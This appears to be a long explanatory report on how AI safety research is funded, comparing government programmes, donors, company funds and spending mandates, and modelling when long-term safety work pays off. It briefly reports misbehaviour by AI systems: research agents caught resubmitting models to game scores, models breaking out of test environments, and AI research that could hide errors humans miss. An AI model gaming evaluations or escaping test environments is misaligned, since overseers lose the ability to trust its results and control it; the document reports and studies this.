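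In 2025, the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. The work supports enforcement of the EU's AI law, so it is closer to testing than to long-term research.

The table puts these programmes side by side. The amounts are announced budgets, and some cover several years.

| Programme | Money | Period | Main kind of work |
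|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million, plus £120 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30; period of the extra money not stated | Testing and security, with some alignment research |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly from companies | From 2025 | Mixed, with a lot of slow-payoff research |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Mostly slow-payoff research |
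| US AI Safety Institute, under its first name | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 | Testing and standards |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $20 million | From 2023, in multi-year grants | Mostly foundational research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Mixed |

The programmes with the most research that is slow to produce useful results are mostly at research funders or pay researchers outside government, while the institutes that advise ministers do more testing. One would expect this if ministers want answers they can use while still in office. The separation also gives the slower research some protection, because a minister who changes an institute's mission does not automatically change what a separate research agency funds.

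### A few donors and one bankruptcy

Philanthropists can support a project for longer than a minister stays in office, but researchers who rely on them often depend on very few people. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made more than 70% of the philanthropic grants counted for 2025. In February that year, it invited applications for about $40 million of technical safety research, including theoretical work. If it had closed that programme, researchers would have lost more money than the whole Alignment Project provides.

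A donor can stop funding a cause even when it still has the money. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do much of their giving, withdrew from several causes, including research on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally. It continued to fund AI safety, but researchers in the causes it left had to find other funders, and some of their fields had hardly any.

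The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of donors' money disappearing. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues started it in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of its main causes. The fund hoped to give at least $100 million that year, possibly up to $1 billion, and by September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

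FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried and his associates had spent billions of dollars of customers' money. The Future Fund's staff had resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised.

Grantees who had already received money could also lose it. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can often recover gifts it made in the two years before it filed, and in some cases earlier ones. A grantee that had hired staff in good faith might still have to return the grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that supported work on AI risk among other causes, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

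The effect on a small research group could be worse than the size of its grant suggests. Suppose the fund had promised a group $600,000 over two years and paid half. The group would lose the $300,000 still to come. If its lawyers advised it to set aside the $300,000 it had received in case the bankruptcy estate claimed it, the group would have nothing to spend and might have to end a two-year project within weeks.

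Open Philanthropy invited some of the affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, which limited the damage. But it had less money than before too. Moskovitz cofounded Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants that year. Two donors in different industries therefore became less able to give at about the same time, partly because investors had turned against both cryptocurrency and technology shares. Meta's shares recovered in 2023, but researchers who had already taken other jobs may not have come back.

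FTX also owned a large stake in Anthropic, which it bought for about $500 million. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. The profit helped repay FTX's customers and other creditors, who had a stronger legal claim than researchers waiting for a grant.

### The companies' joint fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. The companies and four philanthropic partners together provided just over $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). One partner, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, had not yet formally committed its share.

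The fund's main purpose was to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. It described this as a way for the companies to keep their promise at the White House to let outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Independent tests are valuable near-term safety work, but a fund that the companies set up to meet that promise had little reason to pay for ten years of theoretical research.

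It was also small. Even if the four companies had provided all $10 million in equal shares, each would have paid $2.5 million, about 0.05% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions a $1 million grant from OpenAI's nonprofit "to an A.I. safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded". It is unclear from this wording whether the fund or the institute disbanded. Either way, grantees can face disruption from an intermediary as well as from a donor.

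### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave away very little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and its grants in 2024 came to $7.6 million. One of them was $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research, Observer reports. OpenAI closed its own Superalignment team that same year.

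The OpenAI Foundation became rich in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and gave it a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It promised to spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI, but did not set a deadline. That would be $2.5 billion a year if spread over ten years, or $1 billion a year over 25.

A tax filing valued the shares and rights to shares held by OpenAI's foundation at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The same filing shows that the foundation began the year with only about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants. Almost none of the grant money was left for safety research, because $40.5 million went to a programme for local community organisations, according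 to Observer.

Giving has risen quickly since then. In March 2026 the foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved commitments of that size within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Much of this has gone to other causes:

- about $250 million to study the effects of AI on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026)
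- $100 million for a first round of grants in medical research
- $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, announced in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

Safety research comes under the AI resilience programme, led by OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba. In mid-2026, the programme was finalising more than $130 million of grants. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. It does not give a budget for each. If the $130 million were split equally, model safety would receive about $33 million, or roughly 3% of the $1 billion.

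Even the model-safety money will not all go to research that takes a long time to produce results. OpenAI described this part of the programme as supporting independent testing, stronger industry standards and "foundational research". Zaremba wrote that the foundation chose its four areas because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". He also wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, whereas the foundation now considers alignment critical but only one part of the problem. The foundation may well be right, since an aligned model could still disrupt the job market. But its view means that alignment researchers will compete for its money with doctors, security engineers and child psychologists.

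### Anthropic's proposed fund

On 18 October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the fund would be worth $100 billion, by La Nación's calculation. Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. With these pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of the company would go to public purposes, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* in The Straits Times.

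Anthropic mentioned donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI affects as possible uses of the fund. It ruled out lobbying and political donations. It did not reserve an amount for safety research, so under the announcement's terms the fund could spend everything on workers. The founders and employees may give more to safety, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, but they can change their minds.

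The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. A private foundation in the US must distribute about 5% of its investments each year, but a limited liability company does not have to, Boston 25 News explains. Anthropic could therefore hold the shares for years without making a grant. It would also have to disclose less than a foundation does. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to meet the 5% rule either, because it is a public charity. If the rule applied, the foundation would have to give away more than $8 billion a year.

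Anthropic's fund could grow faster than the company. For every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline it has yet to announce, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the fund's initial 5% is worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rises to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the 2%, the fund has 7%, worth $105 billion, which is more than double its initial value. This would be excellent for grantees in a boom, but it would also encourage the fund's managers to start programmes that they could not afford after a fall.

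### What happens when the shares halve

Suppose a fund holds only AI shares, worth $10 billion, and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. If the share price halves, its annual grants fall to $250 million, even though its managers are just as interested in safety and the research is just as promising.

The next table compares this with other arrangements that start at $500 million a year, assuming that the share price stays at the lower level and that small gains replace whatever the fund spends. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

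| Arrangement | Before the fall | First year after | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund gives 5% of its current value | 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Fund gives 5% of its average value over three years | 500 | 417 | 333 | 250 |
| Government renews an annual appropriation | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| New government ends the appropriation in the second year | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging, which many university endowments use, gives a research group two years to finish a project or look for another funder, though it does not prevent the cut. Government money depends on a yearly vote rather than directly on the share price, and a single vote can remove all of it.

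When a fund shrinks, multi-year grants protect the researchers who already have them but leave less money for new applicants. Suppose the fund makes three-year grants and pays them in equal instalments. In a normal year, $333 million of its $500 million goes to grants it awarded in the previous two years, and $167 million starts new ones. After the shares halve, the fund's 5% comes to $250 million, but it still owes $333 million. It can pay that by spending 6.7% of what it has left and awarding no new grants. Researchers in the second year of a project would then keep their full funding, while someone who had just finished a doctorate and applied for a first grant would get nothing.

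A funder could avoid this by selling enough shares to cover the whole grant on the day it promises the money. The grantee would then depend on the share price only when applying for the next grant.

The OpenAI Foundation could absorb a much larger fall in its assets than the fund in the example without cutting its giving. Its $1 billion pledge is about 0.6% of its reported assets, so if its shares halved in value, it could give the same amount and still spend only 1.2% a year. The 5% calculation better suits a fund that gives away as much as it can afford. The foundation's more immediate difficulty may be turning shares into cash, because OpenAI is not yet listed on a stock market. Selling a large part of the stake could also lower the share price and weaken the foundation's influence over the company.

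For the field as a whole, the bigger problem is that many funders could lose money at the same time. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports safety research. A fall in AI shares would reduce the value of their holdings, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the fortunes of Anthropic's founders. The AI companies might also cut their own research at the same time because they could no longer raise money easily. A researcher with grants from three of these donors might therefore still not be well protected.

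How much this would hurt depends on why the shares fell. If investors decided that AI was advancing more slowly than expected, companies would probably need fewer chips, and the price of compute would fall. If chip-hours became 30% cheaper, $250 million would buy what $357 million had bought before, so a group that spent all its money on compute would lose 29% of its experiments rather than half. Slower progress would also give researchers more time. But if the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, safety research would lose money just as the need for it became most obvious. Governments might then make up some of the loss, as Britain's response to the 2026 incidents suggests, though probably with more money for testing and security than for research that is slow to produce results.

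Owning AI shares also gives a funder a reason to avoid some kinds of research. If a project found that a company's models were too dangerous to sell, and the news reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than its whole pledge for the year. There is no public evidence that the foundation has turned down a project for this reason, and its legal duty is to its charitable mission, not to the share price. Still, a researcher planning such a project has good reason to look for at least one funder that owns no AI shares, which may increasingly mean a government.

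## Is it a mistake to favour near-term work when time may be short?

Favouring near-term work makes sense if dangerous AI systems will probably arrive within a few years, but this argument is easy to overstate. Even with a 50% chance that they arrive in the next three and a half years, a five-year project is the better choice if it would be worth a little over twice as much as a one-year project of the same cost. The choice also depends on whether the longer project has steps that nobody can speed up later, and on how much of the research AI will soon be able to do.

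### The case for the near term

Safety research can prevent harm only if it is done before the harm occurs. A developer that expects to train a dangerous model in two years therefore has good reason to put its best people on security, monitoring and testing, even if they would learn more from a ten-year theory project.

Work on current models also gives quick feedback. An engineer who builds a monitor can plant bad behaviour, see whether the monitor catches it, and fix the monitor the same week. A theorist studying how to supervise a system that doesn't exist yet can't run such a test and may spend years on a mistake.

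The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord (2014) called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spent ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might learn that another risk was more urgent, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

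He argued for delay because he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If dangerous systems are now much closer, his argument supports doing direct work now, especially on current models. Its implications for research that is slow to produce results are less clear. Such research may not be finished in time if dangerous systems are three years away, though researchers would have a fair idea of what those systems will look like. A 20-year wait would give them time to finish, but they might be working on the wrong problem.

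The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A brief pause would be most useful if researchers already had good methods to try during it, and some of those methods may take years to develop.

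### Steps that extra staff cannot compress

Some research has to be done in sequence, a property Ord calls serial depth. He compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Suppose a method for supervising very capable AI needs four experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, and each takes ten researchers a year. Forty researchers might cut each experiment to eight months by running more trials at once, but the project would still take 32 months. A company that starts it when dangerous systems are a year away won't finish in time, however much it spends.

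Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other arguments. The examples he knew from business suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead. These examples are weak evidence about alignment, because a company developing a product usually knows what it is trying to build.

Early results can also be useful long before a project ends, because they affect what other people work on. Suppose ten teams plan to spend five years developing a way to read models' aims from their internal workings, but the approach will not work on large models. If someone discovers this after one year, the field can redirect the remaining 40 team-years of work, compared with only ten if the discovery takes four years.

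Ord exempts this kind of early research from his case for delay, along with research that gives the field enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. He thought an hour spent building a movement early on could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. A research programme that is slow to produce results but trains doctoral students has some of the same benefit, since its graduates can also build next year's monitors.

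### The odds of finishing in time

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of finishing late should matter. Let *h* be the hazard, the yearly rate at which dangerous systems arrive if they have not arrived already, and suppose it stays constant. A project that takes *T* years then finishes before they arrive with probability

*P* = *e*⁻ʰᵀ

With a hazard of 20%, a one-year project finishes in time with probability 0.82 and a five-year project with probability 0.37. If late results are worthless and the two projects cost the same, the five-year project must be worth about 2.2 times as much to be the better choice. The table covers a range of hazards and project lengths.

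| Yearly hazard | Even chance of arrival within | One-year project in time | Five-year project in time | Ten-year project in time | Value a five-year project needs | Value a ten-year project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9 years | 95% | 78% | 61% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 90% | 61% | 37% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 82% | 37% | 14% | 2.2 times | 6.0 times |
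| 40% | 1.7 years | 67% | 14% | 2% | 5.0 times | 37 times |

At a hazard of 5% or 10%, the penalty for a five-year project is small compared with the uncertainty about the value of research. At 40%, very few ten-year projects could be worth starting. A short training delay makes little difference. If it held off dangerous systems for the six weeks that Anthropic announced, a five-year project's chance of finishing in time at a 20% hazard would rise from 37% to 38%.

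Assuming equal cost favours the longer project, because a team could do five one-year projects in the five years it takes. At a hazard of 20%, an average of 2.9 of those five would finish in time, so the long project would have to be worth nearly eight times as much as one of them to match their combined expected value. Most of that multiple comes from the difference in project length, since the long project would have to be worth five times as much even if there were no hazard. The hazard of AI arriving first raises the multiple by about 55%.

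Nobody knows the hazard, and this uncertainty favours longer projects. If hazards of 5% and 40% a year are equally likely, a five-year project has a 46% chance of finishing in time and a one-year project has an 81% chance, so the longer project must be worth 1.8 times as much to justify choosing it. A manager who used the average hazard of 22.5% would require it to be worth 2.5 times as much. That calculation overlooks the possibility that there is plenty of time, which accounts for most of the longer project's chance of success. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people who take their uncertainty about AI's arrival seriously should plan differently, particularly when they decide together on a portfolio of work.

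The calculation also assumes that a one-year result stays useful until dangerous systems arrive. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 4% to 16% a year. If one-year results lost usefulness at that rate and five-year results lost none, the five-year project would need to be worth only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much at a 20% hazard. This is the most favourable case for slow-payoff research, since five-year results can go out of date too.

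Late results can still be useful. If danger builds up over several generations of models, a method that arrives too late for the first dangerous model could make the next one safer.

### How much to spend, and when

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a one-time risk of extinction that people can reduce by consuming less in the years before it. In his main case the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If people spend the equivalent of *G* years' GDP in total, the remaining risk is therefore

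0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ᴳ

Jones values a life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
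| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

If people have five years instead of ten, they should spend slightly more each year. That makes up for only part of the lost time, so total spending falls from 158% of a year's GDP to 85% and more of the risk remains.

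Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best yearly spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

The model's figures for what money can achieve are guesses. It also assumes that a dollar is as useful in the ninth year as in the first, and doesn't limit how many researchers the money can hire. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 500 times what the eleven philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Jones makes a good case that people should be willing to pay a lot to reduce the risk, but his model can't show how fast safety research could grow or how to divide it.

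Cook and Corlouer model when a single funder should spend its money to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save the money and let it grow, or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, depending on the median date for AGI and the difficulty of making it safe.

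| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned about AI risk were then spending at most 3% a year, so every case in the table called for faster spending. The funder should spend fastest if the problem is hard and AGI is close. If the problem is hard but AGI is far off, it should save, because a small effort now would barely improve the odds, while a much larger effort later might improve them more.

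These results depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research spending increases that year's progress by only 23%. At that rate, a funder who spreads a budget evenly over five years gets about three times as much progress as one who spends it all in one year. This is the closest their model comes to Ord's serial depth, and it is a reason to start early and fund research steadily rather than wait for an emergency.

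Cook estimated the model's inputs, of which there are around 40, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each but sometimes no more. One input, the wealth available to effective altruists, who fund much AI safety work, soon proved badly wrong. The paper put it at $32.3 billion, but more than half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. The risk of losing its money gives a funder another reason to spend it sooner.

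A model by the economist Li Gan concerns a much shorter period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the 18 months in which AI might go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. He asks when a company should pause for a year and move its capabilities compute to safety research. An extra month of safety research reduces the total hazard by about

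*mA* − *w*

where *A* is the hazard still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month's research removes, and *w* is the danger from the current model during that month. At the usual level of safety research, this is positive until about month 16. After that, the current model is already so dangerous, and so little of the hazard is still to come, that more time does more harm than good.

In Gan's main scenario, the company should pause at the beginning, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If later models make safety research three times as productive, pausing at the beginning is still best. If half of what researchers learn early is useless by the end, the company should wait two months, but the gain from waiting is tiny. Waiting matters only when both are true, in which case the best time to pause is just after month nine and the chance of catastrophe is 27% instead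 of 30%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion about dividing chips between safety research and customers. Unless safety research quickly becomes more productive, it should get relatively more chips early on, because early knowledge reduces every later hazard. Both papers take their starting risk of 75% from another group's worked example, so the size of the benefits they estimate means little. Their comparison of early and late research is more useful, but it also depends on how well early knowledge carries over to later models.

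### If AI can do the research

Safety research would probably become much more productive if AI could do it, and OpenAI planned to have its Superalignment team make that possible. There is now some evidence that AI can do this research for well-defined problems. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

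For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several benchmarks and rejected it if it had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

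The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

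Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. With a week and the same chips, the researchers might have done much better.

The choice of problems is a more important limit. Public benchmarks already measured all ten behaviours, so the agents could tell within about an hour whether a method had worked. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. In 48 hours, an agent can run dozens of half-hour tests but not one three-day test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

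Agents may also cheat. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. That is only 2.4%, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that automated research will be hardest to check where it matters most. They worry most about tasks that have no clear right answer and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding whether experiments on weak models show that a much stronger one is safe. Developers can't safely settle that question by releasing the stronger model to see what it does.

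An AI trained to produce research that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little better as evidence than one. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

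Bowkis and colleagues make their case by argument rather than experiment, and human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors. But in most sciences, later experiments can expose a mistake before it does much damage, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken safety assessment may not be able to correct the mistake in time. The two remedies Bowkis and colleagues discuss are training AI on tasks that people can check, in the hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't, and breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither works reliably yet, and developing them could easily take years.

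Automation can be a reason to wait or to hurry. Suppose AI will make most research five times as fast, starting two years from now. A five-year project that begins today completes two years' work at normal speed and the rest in about seven months, so it finishes 2.6 years from now. If it begins in two years instead, it finishes three years from now. Starting today costs two years' salaries and saves less than five months, so waiting may be sensible.

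Now suppose AI can't speed up two of the five years of work, such as finding out whether human judges can catch errors in AI's research. A team that starts those steps today still finishes after 2.6 years, while a team that waits finishes after 4.6. At a hazard of 20%, waiting reduces the chance of finishing in time from 59% to 40%. Managers should therefore postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply, unless they need the results now, and start early on whatever people must learn before they can trust AI's results.

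### When the shift is a mistake

Moving people to near-term work makes sense when managers have good reason to expect dangerous systems soon and the people they move can finish something useful before those systems arrive. The transfers at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may well meet this standard, since both companies' models had recently broken out of test environments and leaders at both worried about the pace of progress.

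A temporary transfer also harms research that takes years to produce results much less than a permanent one does. If a team leaves a new five-year project for three months to build a monitor, the project's chance of finishing in time falls only from 37% to 35% at a hazard of 20% a year. If the team never returns, the project may never finish.

The time a project still needs matters more than its total length. A five-year project with one year left has the same 82% chance of finishing in time as a new one-year project, so it would be a mistake to cancel it on the grounds that long-term research takes too long. Short timelines are a reason not to start some long projects, but a much weaker reason to abandon nearly finished ones.

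Concentrating on near-term work can also be a mistake for the field even when it is right for a single company. Suppose the field divides its money 60–40 between near-term and slow-payoff work, and returns within each diminish at the rate Cook and Corlouer assume for research. A move to 90–10 would increase near-term progress by about 13% and reduce slow-payoff progress by about 34%. One company could make that change without much harm if others kept funding the slower work. But companies that face the same competitors and respond to the same incidents will probably all shift at the same time.

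If a company's managers think five years is too long to wait for a safety result, they should have similar doubts about five-year projects to improve its models. If they cut only the safety projects, they are probably responding to competition or quarterly reviews rather than to a forecast that time is short. The hardest decision to defend would be to rely on AI for future alignment research while cutting research on how to check its work, because people need those checks before they can use the results.

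## Which commitments and mandates protect slow-payoff research?

Very little protects slow-payoff AI safety research. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union don't set a minimum for spending on safety research, and the rules AI companies set for themselves mostly reward work that helps the next model pass its tests. US medical research offers better examples. Some of its reserved shares of funding lasted for decades, although part of the money went to projects that had little to do with the original purpose.

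To compare these protections, it helps to ask what the reserved amount is a share of, which work counts, how long the promise lasts, who checks that it is kept, and who can suspend it. OpenAI's 20% pledge was vague about what the 20% was a share of and which work counted, and no outsider could check whether it was kept.

### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a fixed share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), where Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, a third of which would have been about $1.7 billion.

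The eligible work covers nine areas. Some of it, such as finding ways to supervise systems that can mislead their overseers, will probably take years. But the areas also include reducing bias, testing models for dangerous abilities and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a company could spend the whole third on near-term work. Bengio and colleagues wanted researchers to work "with an eye toward powerful future systems" but didn't reserve any of the money for such work. They also didn't name an auditor or a time period.

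Scientists from China and Western countries made almost the same request in October 2023, at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England. They asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao put their names to both texts, so the second text is not an independent endorsement of the one-third figure.

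No frontier developer appears to have committed a third, or any other fixed share, of its research budget to safety. OpenAI's pledge applied only to compute it had already secured.

### A quarter of all compute

A more detailed proposal, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would have US law require frontier developers to use a minimum of perhaps 25% of their compute for safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. Another 70% or so would have to serve outside customers, leaving about 5% for improving capabilities. The proposal is therefore a way to slow AI down as well as fund safety.

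A commitment of a quarter of all compute can be larger than a commitment of a third of research compute. Gan's model of compute allocation starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A third of its research compute would be about 18% of the total, compared with 25% under the first commitment. The gap would widen if the company moved most of its chips to customers, because its research compute would shrink while its total compute stayed the same.

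The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will mix the two. It proposes that auditors check that a company has published the results and most of the code, rather than classify each project. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its product would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

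A requirement to publish may also discourage researchers from running safety experiments on their company's real models and code, because publishing the experiments would reveal secrets. Their results would then be less relevant to those models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would also start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked. The initial minimum would be low enough that little harm would result if companies spent it all on capabilities.

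This rule would probably help slow-payoff research somewhat, because companies would have less reason to prefer safety work with a commercial use. They would still somewhat prefer near-term work because it protects their own products sooner.

The extra compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models and keeps the chips used for that research from customers for longer. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss if customers would receive less than 63.5% of compute after the period of rapid progress ends. Above that, taking it from customers does. Which loss is smaller also depends on how much of its compute a company uses for research. At one frontier developer, at least 73% of compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than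 serving paying customers, which is enough in the model to make capability research the source with the smaller loss.

Gan also tested rules that set a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. They did only slightly worse than rules chosen once that was known, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. That exception matters a lot if the share includes work on human feedback, and less if it is limited to research on containing misaligned models.

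### How reserved money fared elsewhere

The closest precedent for a safety share is the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, soon to lead the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project, promised to spend some of its budget on the ethical and social problems the project might cause. The programme began with about 3% of the genome budget, and in 1993 Congress set a legal minimum of 5%.

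The law lets the genome institute's director spend less in a year when too few ethics proposals are good enough, but the director has to certify this to committees in both houses of Congress. This is sensible because the exception avoids wasting money on poor projects, and the certification makes it awkward to cut the programme quietly.

By the mid-2010s the programme had spent more than $300 million. It helped create a new academic field, and its researchers studied genetic discrimination for years before Congress banned some forms of it in 2008. Critics complained that it produced many papers and had little influence on policy. The genome institute also chose which of its critics to fund, and an outside working group that advised the programme ended in the late 1990s after disputes over its role and independence. An AI company that managed the share of its own budget reserved for safety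 research would have the same conflict of interest.

From the early 1990s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reserved about 10% of its budget for AIDS research under an agreement with Congress that was never made law. When the agency's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, AIDS funding rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year without anyone having to make a new case for it. The 10% share lasted for over two decades, despite repeated failures to develop a vaccine. Few slow-payoff AI projects could count on funding for that long through similar setbacks.

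The 10% rule's weakness was its definition of AIDS research. NIH's institutes had a fixed share to fill, which gave them a reason to describe loosely related work as AIDS research. NIH reviewed its grants and found that some had little connection to its main AIDS priorities. In December 2015 it ended the rule and said it would choose projects by scientific priority instead.

AIDS funding stayed at about $3 billion a year for several years and reached about $3.3 billion in 2023. But the total NIH budget grew from about $30 billion to more than $47 billion over the same period, so the AIDS share fell to around 7%. Under the 10% rule, AIDS funding would have been about $1.4 billion higher. Habit and existing grant-holders may therefore be enough to protect a programme's current funding, but its share of future growth depends on the rule. AI companies' budgets are growing much faster than NIH's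 ever did, so a safety programme with flat funding would soon be a tiny part of the total.

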